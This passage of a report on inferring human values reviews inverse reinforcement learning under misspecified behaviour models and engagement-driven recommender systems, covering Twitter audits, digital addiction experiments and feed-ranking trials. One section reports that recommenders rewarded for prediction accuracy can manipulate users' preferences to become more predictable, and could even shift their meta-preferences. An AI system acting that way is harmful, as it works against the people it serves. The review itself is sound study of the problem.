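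The relations also can't determine whether each value is positive or negative. If we reverse the sign of every value Miriam holds for its own sake, the formula reverses the sign of all her other values. She would then want the flu and dislike the vaccine in the same proportions, and a planner that always picks the worse option would still choose the vaccine. The system must start with at least one known value or assume that Miriam acts on her values in the usual way.

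False beliefs raise a different problem. Suppose someone wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health. The formula can represent both the value they now place on smoking and the lower value they would place on it if they knew how it affects their health. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of these values an AI should act on.

### Settling for an adequate account

How much these failures matter depends on the modeller's goal. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as the attempt to learn, from human behaviour, a utility function that would be safe for a powerful AI to maximise. To see whether this is possible in principle, Shah assumes unlimited data, including what a person would do in a simulated world with false memories of their life. A reader replied that somebody with different memories might be a different person with different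 values. Shah accepted that, if so, there is good reason to think the search for a person's one true utility function is doomed, and suggested starting from the person as they are now.

A system that keeps several candidate rewards still faces this difficulty. As Shah notes in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, once the system has learned everything it can, it will maximise the average of the remaining candidates, which is again a single function. If the pull pair and the reversed pull pair are equally probable, their average reward is zero for both foods, and the assistant has no reason to serve either. Another option is to maximise less, as a *quantilizer* does by picking at random from the best few per cent of a set of actions. This makes it less likely to choose an action that only looks good because of an error in the inferred reward.

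In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong settles for an adequate account of a person's values instead of the one correct account. An adequate account must not lead to disaster, as judged by the person's current values, and anything the person values strongly must strongly influence the result unless their other values oppose it. For someone who loves bacon and wants to stay slim, the reward function would give weight to both. Modellers could then revise the account as they found problems.

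Armstrong acknowledges that this involves arbitrary choices. Suppose the bacon lover has no opinion on liposuction, which would let them have both. They might oppose it if they first hear it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but accept it if they first hear it described as something efficient people do. Armstrong proposes averaging over the opinions the person might form without undue influence from the AI, but still has to define undue influence. He also concedes that different modellers could reach different but adequate accounts of the same person. The system also needs normative assumptions from the start, because it must include a rough idea of what the person would consider a disaster.

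In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano defends a more modest goal. A narrow system learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or wants to fix a bug without causing new ones, and corrects only errors that the user would recognise as errors. Christiano thinks this could achieve more than it seems, because people also have clear general aims, such as staying in control of the AI systems they use, and because such a system could help them think through their larger goals. But he concedes that it may not be enough in the long run, when machines can make much better plans than a person would think of.

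The modest approach also relies on the user's corrections, which are behaviour too. An assistant for the invented diner might bring the fruit the diner ordered the day before and swap it for dessert if the diner objects. This doesn't avoid deciding what the diner values, because it gives the final say to the diner at the table, where food within reach is tempting.

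## How errors in the behaviour model distort the inferred reward

Even after a modeller has settled what to count as a mistake, some details of the behaviour model will be wrong. Suppose everyone agrees that the pull of food within reach is not part of what the invented diner values, and that the true pull is 1.5. A modeller who assumes a pull of 1.3 will infer that fruit leads by 0.45 instead of the true 0.65, which does little harm. One who assumes no pull will infer that dessert leads by 0.85. Chan and colleagues found that inference with a wrong planner can be worse than no inference, so a modeller needs to know how accurate the behaviour model has to be.

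### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. They describe the reward by one or more adjustable numbers, and measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred numbers and the true ones. For the error in the behaviour model they use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

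KL = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a)),

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and q(a) is the probability that the assumed model gives to a when supplied with the person's true reward. It is zero if the two agree. Otherwise it equals the amount by which the model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) exceeds the best possible. Given the diner's true reward, the model without a pull predicts dessert on 34% of evenings. It scores 0.88 on the actual choices, where the best possible is 0.61, so the divergence is 0.27.

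The encouraging theorem is

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL,

where the average runs over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. To picture it, plot the logarithm of an action's probability against one of the reward numbers. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. It can rise and then fall, but it can't fall and then rise again. The likelihood of the data then has a single, fairly sharp peak, and a small change in the model can't move that peak far.

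The diner meets the condition. For a choice between two options, the curvature is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of either option. If we know that the difference in value between dessert and fruit lies between −1 and 1, the smallest curvature is 0.07, so c is 0.07.

| Assumed pull (true pull 1.5) | KL divergence | Squared error in the reward | Upper limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
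| 1.3 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| None | 0.27 | 2.25 | 7.6 |

The limit in the first row is useful, but the one in the second row isn't, because the squared distance between two numbers from −1 to 1 can't exceed 4 anyway. The theorem also becomes weaker as choices become more predictable, because P × (1 − P) approaches zero.

A modeller can't calculate the divergence in practice, because that requires the true reward. Nor can they detect the error from the fit, because the model without a pull still matches the diner's choices at the table. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect better behaviour models to give better rewards, but a modeller can't use it to work out how wrong a particular reward is.

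Hong and colleagues also apply the theorem to two biases, errors in the person's beliefs about the dynamics and errors in their discount. In each case, the limit on the divergence grows in proportion to the error. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount of 0.98, for example, the limit is 75,000 times the error in the transition probabilities.

Some sensible behaviour breaks the log-concavity condition. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone in the centre of a three-by-three grid, for whom going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ rises, going up becomes less attractive and then more attractive. An observer who sees the person go up can't tell whether θ is low or high, so a slight change in the assumed model could move the estimate from one to the other.

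### A tiny error that ruins the inference

The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward. Yet when the model is used to infer that person's reward, the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

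One example is a person who picks a number between 0 and 1 and gets the highest reward when it equals their taste, θ. The observer sees one choice, the number 1, and uses the noisily optimal rule to infer that θ is near 1, when it is actually near 0. The person follows the rule everywhere except in a tiny interval around 1, where they multiply the weight of each number by a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, the person still hardly ever picks a number inside it, so the divergence between the rule and their behaviour stays tiny, even though no single number is more likely than the one the observer saw.

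Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because it places the bias exactly at the recorded action, and only for people whose θ is below 0.001. The construction violates the log-concavity condition, since the probability of picking 1 jumps as θ crosses 0.001. A second sample from the same person would almost certainly differ from the first and reveal the mistake. The theorem shows that no guarantee can hold for every conceivable person, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary biases to cause such errors.

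### Testing ordinary biases

Hong and colleagues studied the effects of ordinary biases by simulating people on three small grids. Each person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and had to avoid lava on a surface where 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. An observer inferred the value of the goal, assuming that the person knew the risks and discounted correctly. But some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others gave too little weight to later rewards.

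In all three grids, small divergences came with small errors in the reward. The divergence was also a better guide to the reward error than the size of the bias was. In one grid, underestimating the slips distorted the reward faster than in the other two, but it also raised the divergence faster.

The results were similar in a version of Lunar Lander in which the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed or had not finished learning to fly.

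Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow for gravity. The observer's model combined a near-optimal policy with the imitation policy. As the imitation policy's share grew, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

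This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The observer had to infer only one number, as in the other experiments. Each new mixture was also closer to the imitation policy by design, whereas a modeller trying to improve a theory of human behaviour may replace one mistake with another.

### Which false assumptions each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023) set a stricter standard in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Assuming unlimited data, they ask which false assumptions about the planner still let the modeller identify the best policy, or rank all policies, without error.

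| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policy right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily optimal | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

The second row shows why the noisily optimal rule often works despite being false. Suppose the diner feels no pull, follows the rule on 90% of evenings and picks at random on the rest. A modeller who ignores the random evenings will misjudge the size of the preference but still serve the right food, because the diner chooses it most often.

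Mistaking one standard model for another can do more harm. In the earlier example with three fruits in the kitchen, a diner whose behaviour fitted the causal entropy model walked there on 53% of evenings, although dessert was the better choice. A modeller who assumed noisy optimality would conclude that walking there was better and send the diner to the kitchen every time.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate this with a slippery floor, where someone who steps right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. In a version of their example, one person gets a reward of 1 for any of these three moves. Another loses 1 for moving straight right but gains 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If moves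 to the left have the opposite rewards, the two people behave identically on the slippery floor. An observer who thinks the floor is dry will conclude that both enjoy moving straight right, but the second person dislikes it and would go left on a dry floor.

### Why the two teams reach different conclusions

An exact standard can make a trivial error look serious, so the 2024 paper also uses the measure from 0 to 1 described earlier. This measure is 0 if two rewards rank policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Even the smallest error in the discount or the dynamics rules out any guarantee of a value below 0.5. Skalse and Abate also prove that under any behaviour model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can reverse the inferred ranking.

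This result is compatible with the encouraging theorem because the two teams measure error differently. Suppose the diner values fruit more by 0.01 but feels a pull of 0.02 towards dessert that the modeller has missed. The diner takes dessert on 50.25% of evenings instead of 49.75%, and the modeller infers that dessert leads by 0.01. The squared error is 0.0004, which is almost perfect by Hong and colleagues' measure. Skalse and Abate's measure gives 1, the worst possible score, because the inferred ranking is backwards.

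An assistant that relied on this inference would serve the worse food every evening, for a loss of 0.01 each time. This is a total failure by Skalse and Abate's measure, which compares the loss with the most the diner could lose in that setting. A modeller who cares about the absolute loss could ignore this failure. In their longer article, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely. But excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can consist of large numbers that cancel out, as in potential shaping, plus a tiny part that determines the choice.

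A small squared error in the inferred reward can still be harmful. Hong and colleagues avoided measuring how well a system performs with the inferred reward because some environments amplify small errors in it. Losses also add up if the diner loses a little value ten thousand times, or if an assistant makes the same small error for ten thousand diners.

The teams also make different assumptions about the possible rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that a correct behaviour model would determine a single reward. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true, since several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and that the log-concavity condition is largely unexamined. Their own results are for the worst case, so one unusual pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee. The slippery-floor example, for instance, requires someone who likes slipping diagonally and dislikes going straight.

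Restricting the reward can remove such cases. Suppose we know that dessert is worth 2 to the diner and the walk to the kitchen is worth −0.65, and only the value of fruit is unknown. If we assume a discount of 0.89 instead of the correct 0.9, we infer that fruit is worth 2.02 instead of 2. Without the restriction, the same mistake could reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate agree that restrictions may preserve some guarantees, but the true reward has to satisfy the restrictions. A modeller who wrongly fixed the value of the walk at zero would get a precise but misleading value for fruit.

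### Wrong about the options, the knowledge or the plan

A modeller can have the right rule for how people choose and still misunderstand the situation they chose in. In an Alignment Forum post, Steinhardt and Evans describe three such errors, which concern the actions available to the person, the information they had, and the length of their plans.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the first error. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

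Researchers simulated this kind of error on four grids with lava, using random sets of routes for both the person's actual options and what the robot thought those options were. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, because the robot usually ended up with the same plan anyway, but some losses were very large. The worst occurred when the robot wrongly thought the person had a better route available and also missed some routes the person did have. In the most extreme case, the robot took the person's choice to be the worst one possible and learned nearly the opposite of the true reward.

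An ordinary misunderstanding can also cause a large error. In another grid, the simulated person walked through lava because they thought every route had to end at the goal. The robot's model allowed the person to stop elsewhere and avoid the lava, so the robot misjudged how much they disliked it. Freedman and colleagues note that a mismatch is easy to detect when the person does something the robot's model treats as impossible. The robot should then fall back on a safe default.

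The second error includes overlooking a person's false beliefs, as in the example of the closed noodle shop. The observer can also lack information that the person has. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

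Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing for the doctors to be right. They fit one reward to all the patients, then find the smallest adjustments to it for individual patients that make the recorded treatments look near-optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the records leave out something important. But this assumes the doctors are competent, and a modeller who trusted the records more than the doctors would take the same adjustments as evidence of errors of judgement.

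The third error arises because people do unpleasant things to reach distant goals. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the plan works would make it less accurate than the first. Choosing by accuracy alone would then favour the wrong model. The mistake would show if someone offered a short cut to the goal, because the wrong model predicts that the person would turn it down.

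A person's delay can distort the inferred reward in the same way. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone with nine days to finish a tedious paper, who waits until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes noisy optimality assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper. When the person finishes it, the model explains the whole episode as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

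Many companies hold short records of many people instead of a long record of each person, which makes long plans hard to detect. Even a long record may cover only what happens online. It might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam they were preparing for.

### Checking whether a conclusion depends on the model

Since the true reward is unknown, a modeller can't measure the error directly, but can fit several plausible models and see whether the decision changes. The models should differ in what they assume about the options, what the person knows and how far ahead the person plans, as well as in the choice rule. The table shows this comparison for the three invented models of the diner from the start of the report. The last two columns show the average gain per evening from always serving fruit, compared first with always serving dessert and then with letting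 the diner choose at the table.

| Invented model | NLL at the table | NLL on orders a day ahead | Gain over always dessert | Gain over free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Pull of 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.65 | +0.46 |
| Changing tastes | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.80 | −0.70 |

All three fit the choices at the table equally well, and a poor fit would also have been hard to interpret. The 2025 paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes *statistical* misspecification, where the fitted functions are too limited to represent the behaviour, from *behavioural* misspecification, where the person doesn't follow the assumed planner. More flexible functions can fix the first problem but not the second, where the procedure still returns a well-defined reward that may not be the person's own.

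Ordering a day ahead changes the setting, and those orders are strong evidence against the model without a pull. The two remaining models both rank fruit every evening above dessert every evening, so an assistant that had to pick one food permanently could choose fruit. They differ on whether to overrule the diner at the table. The modeller should leave that question open and look for evidence that separates the two models, such as the prices that Strack and Taubinsky suggest asking for. Only the signs can be compared between rows, because each model has its own scale.

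A changed setting is most useful when the rival models predict different behaviour in it, as with the short cut on the way to day 100. Watching people in several settings can also make the inferred reward more reliable in new ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that this works when the settings' transition probabilities are different enough (linearly independent), even if the reward is not fully determined. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, and finds that the learned reward transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour. But the person must act on the same mistaken goal in every setting, which someone who feels a pull only when food is within reach does not do.

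Rival models can also share a mistake, and some disagreements about what a person values can't be resolved by observing them in other settings. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and not value it. Both theories predict the same behaviour, but they have different implications for whether an assistant should offer him a cigarette.

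## Acting on the model: recommendation systems

A recommendation system predicts what a user will do with each available item, such as click on it, reply to it or watch it to the end, and shows the items the user is predicted to engage with most. A company that treats this engagement as a sign of what people want assumes, like anyone who uses the noisily optimal rule, that people value most what they choose most, and it acts on that assumption for millions of people.

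In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this can go wrong even if the company only wants to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

### A session with two selves

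In their model, a user sees one item after another, and two selves decide whether to go on. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides. After each item, the deliberate self still wants another with probability q. Each item is worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

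A session therefore has two parts. The user first sees 1/(1 − q) wanted items on average, then p/(1 − p) unwanted ones before the impulse lapses. This gives

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user wants five items on average, gains 1 from each, and loses 1 from every unwanted item.

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
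|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 if the user came | −4 if the user came |

The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, and the model assumes that this self correctly predicts how a session will go on average, so at p = 0.9 the user stays away. If a company kept making its content harder to put down, sessions would grow from 5 items to 10, and then the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest sessions have a net value of zero.

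Session length alone can't warn the company. A nine-item session is worth 1 in the table, but with p = 0.5 and q = 0.875 the average session also has nine items and is worth 7. (These values count only what the deliberate self gains, which is a normative assumption.)

### When longer sessions are better

If p is zero and all content is equally valuable per item, longer sessions are better for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the content with the longest sessions can fail to be the best for the user for only two reasons. It may have a higher p, or it may hold the deliberate self's interest for longer while giving less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. For example, ten videos worth 1.5 each have a net value of 5, while five videos worth 3 each have a net value of 10.

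They also limit the damage when neither problem is large. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1, every kind of content is worth between 1.95 and 2.05 per item, and the best content leads to five-item sessions. A company that maximises session length then reduces the user's net value by at most 0.73, out of a possible total of about 5.

A higher p isn't always bad, because content that appeals to impulse can also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. The user does best at p = 0.55, with sessions of about 6 items and a net value of 6.5. Up to that point, the company can raise engagement and welfare together. If it goes on to maximise engagement, sessions reach 14.5 items and the net value falls to zero.

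The company can't tell which case it is in from session lengths alone. It could ask users after each session how worthwhile the session was. In the example from the table, longer sessions would get better ratings than shorter ones at p = 0.5 and worse ratings at p = 0.833, while at p = 0.8 sessions of every length would average 1. The company could also count how many people come back. If a change lengthens the sessions of those who stay but drives others away, it has probably raised p.

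Another test is to insert breaks. Suppose one item in ten is a break that has no value, doesn't appeal to impulse and doesn't satisfy the user's interest. At p = 0.8, sessions shrink from 9 items to 8.1, and the net value rises from 1 to 1.9. At p = 0.5, sessions grow from 6 items to 6.4, and the net value falls from 4 to 3.6. So if breaks make sessions much shorter, many of the items were probably unwanted. Like the orders the diner places a day ahead, sessions with breaks provide a second record of choices, in which impulse has less influence.

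### What people said about their Twitter feeds

The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied this by asking Twitter users directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Around that time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

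In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each participant rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from. The study didn't change anyone's feed, so it compares the contents of the two feeds but doesn't measure the effects of using either one over time.

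| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

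The last two rows are the most relevant to the company's assumption. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement is some evidence of what they want. But for political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones to the algorithm's choices. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

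Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on *stated preferences*, or what people say they want. From each person's roughly twenty tweets, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. A feed that follows people's own ratings could therefore serve them worse if they want a fair picture of their opponents.

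When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more tweets from their own side. That rule relies on the designers' judgement about hostility as well as the user's wishes.

A real feed based on stated preferences might look different, because the pool held only twenty tweets and the algorithm had picked about half of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling, where a few striking tweets may matter most.

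### An experiment on digital addiction

Ratings show what people say about single items, but a person can like every video they watch in an evening and still regret spending the evening that way. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied total time instead. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020 and installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

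A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used these apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. This suggests habit formation, where using an app today increases the desire to use it later.

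Separately, a random 60% of participants got a tool for setting daily limits on each app, with any change taking effect the next day. They weren't paid to use it, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

These results also help distinguish temptation from changing tastes, which can produce the same choices. People who expect to be tempted have a reason to pay for limits, but people whose tastes simply vary from day to day do not, since limits would only stop them from using an app on the days when they value it most. Some participants may have set limits to please the researchers, but that is less likely to explain limits they kept for 12 weeks.

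Allcott and colleagues model temptation in the same form as the invented diner's pull. In advance, a person judges an amount of use x by its utility u(x). At the moment of choice, they act as if it were worth u(x) + γx, where γ is the strength of the temptation. Past use adds to a stock of habit, which makes further use more attractive. With parameters fitted to the experiment, the model implies that removing temptation would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than double the direct effect of the limits because less use today also weakens the habit tomorrow.

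The 31% estimate is less certain than the 22-minute one because it relies on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how fast habits fade. The participants were volunteers, and the pandemic had just begun. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, so simply offering the tool would probably have had less effect. The model also ignores how one person's use affects their friends' use.

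A brief with the same title, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that temptation adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A single correction for everyone would therefore fit many people badly.

People can overuse the apps and still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from temptation at about $20 billion a year across all American users, while estimates of the value people get from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The payments to cut use raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. They had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

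### Recommending with temptation in mind

One remedy is to estimate the pull of each item and allow for it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two scores for each user, *enrichment* (its value to the user) and *temptation* (its immediate appeal). The user picks whatever has the highest

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The alternatives include something outside the platform, such as studying or another app, so the most enriching recommendation is useless if the user ignores it. Anwar and colleagues prove that, if the platform knows all the scores and the odds of each outside option, the best strategy is to recommend the item that maximises

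P × (item's enrichment) + (1 − P) × (average enrichment of the outside options),

where P is the chance that the user picks the item over whatever else is on offer.

Here is an invented example with λ = 0.25. The choice scores of the outside options follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. The last two columns give the expected enrichment when the outside options are worth 2 on average, as aimless scrolling might be, and when they are worth 8 on average, as studying might be.

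| Recommended item | Enrichment | Temptation | Chance the user picks it | Result if the alternative is scrolling | Result if the alternative is studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 10 | 0 | 11% | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 69% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 10 | 92% | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The science show is the best recommendation for someone who would otherwise scroll, because it is tempting enough to compete with scrolling. The documentary is best for a student before an exam, mostly because the student will ignore it and go back to work. A system that maximised clicks would recommend cat videos to both.

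The platform has to estimate these scores from clicks and ratings, which is possible only because Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. The platform must also find out how enriching the outside options are, perhaps by asking people. If people rate a film highly because it was tempting, or because they want to be the sort of person who enjoys it, the estimates will be wrong.

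The method beat four simpler ones in simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items. It also did best in a test built on real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate which films people saw and chose, and they assumed that temptation doesn't affect the ratings. In both tests the users behaved as the model assumes, so the results show that the method works if the model is right, but nobody has shown that it helps real viewers.

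Users can also try to steer the system themselves, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) shows that this takes effort. Suppose someone wants calm music at work, but catchy music keeps them listening for ten songs and calm music for only five. A platform that maximises listening will keep offering catchy music unless the person rejects it more than half the time.

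### Trials with real users

Several recent systems let people say what they want from a feed. *Bonsai* (2025) builds a feed from a description in the user's own words. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranks posts from X (formerly Twitter) by values that users hold. In its study, 141 people judged which of two feeds contained more content reflecting one of their own top values. This tests whether a ranking expresses a value, but not whether people are better off with it.

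*Compass* (2026) puts short prompts for reflection into the feed. A comparison group had controls outside the feed, and one person in that group forgot the controls existed. In interviews, Compass users described themselves as more mindful of what they watched. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than the comparison group did, but neither difference was statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how long they watched things they had said they wanted to avoid.

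Allcott and colleagues make a similar point about time limits, which most phones offer but few people use. They suggest prompting people to set limits, or setting default ones that people can change. They also suggest a wait of a few minutes before people can extend a limit. If temptation fades quickly, even a short wait should bring the choice closer to what the person would have wanted in advance. They randomly varied this wait in their experiment but have not yet published the comparison.

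The largest recent trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), changed the ranking for a social purpose. For six months around the 2024 US election, the researchers used a browser extension to alter what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting compassionate posts, demoting insults or adding reliable news.

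Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so moving away from a company's own ranking doesn't always reduce engagement. Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.04 standard deviations, mainly with the two alternatives that added news or posts that challenge political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, and they left out anyone who removed the extension within a week. The effects could be larger if the companies changed their own rankings, since people who post would adapt too.

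### When the recommender changes what it measures

A system's recommendations can also change what people do later, and the system then learns from the changed behaviour, not just from tastes people already had. In the digital addiction experiment, three weeks of lower use led to lower use for at least six more weeks. A platform that tempts someone into using it more would probably raise their later use too, and its next model would treat that habit as a stronger preference.

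In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a lasting change in whom people follow. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had used the chronological feed before, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no significant effect on which party they supported. Afterwards, 11.7% of those who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

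Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to people still following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow. However, people had chosen their original feed themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in how easily their views change.

This complicates the Twitter audit, which used the most recent tweets from followed accounts as a baseline that reflects people's own choices. Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm had influenced whom people followed. Its true effect could therefore be larger than the difference between the algorithmic feed and this baseline.

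A system that is rewarded for accurate predictions can also gain by making people more predictable. If the invented diner takes dessert on 70% of evenings, the best possible negative log-likelihood is 0.61. If the system got the diner to take dessert on 95% of evenings, the score could improve to 0.20, even if the system understood the diner no better. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites several simulations in which recommenders change people's preferences in this way.

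Ashton and Franklin also review three proposed remedies. A recommender could serve the preferences a user would have had without ever using it. Its designers could penalise it for causing changes that random recommendations would not have caused. Or they could prevent it from using changes in the user as a means to a higher score. Ashton and Franklin object that none of these remedies separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Under the first, for example, a viewer who discovered a love of thrillers through a film service would keep getting the documentaries they used to watch.

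Ashton and Franklin's alternative is to ask people about their *meta-preferences*, the preferences they would like to have. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that changed his taste would be helping him. A recommender could describe the likely effect of its suggestions and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. But it would need to predict how its suggestions change users, and Ashton and Franklin concede that it could also achieve its objective by changing people's meta-preferences.

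## Deciding what to say about the person's values

At some point a modeller has to say what the person values. Saying that a diner values dessert more than fruit goes beyond reporting that the diner takes dessert on 70% of evenings, and economists and philosophers have disagreed for nearly ninety years about what would justify that further claim.

### Preference as consistent choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study preferences without measuring satisfaction. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the basket they bought. The main requirement is that they be consistent and not buy the second basket on another day when they could afford the first. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases passes a related test exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced it. That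 test allows ties but also rules out longer cycles, such as revealing a preference for a over b, b over c and c over a.

Inferring people's welfare from their consistent choices requires further assumptions. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, lists three: people are the best judges of their own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern their judgements, and they choose in order to benefit themselves.

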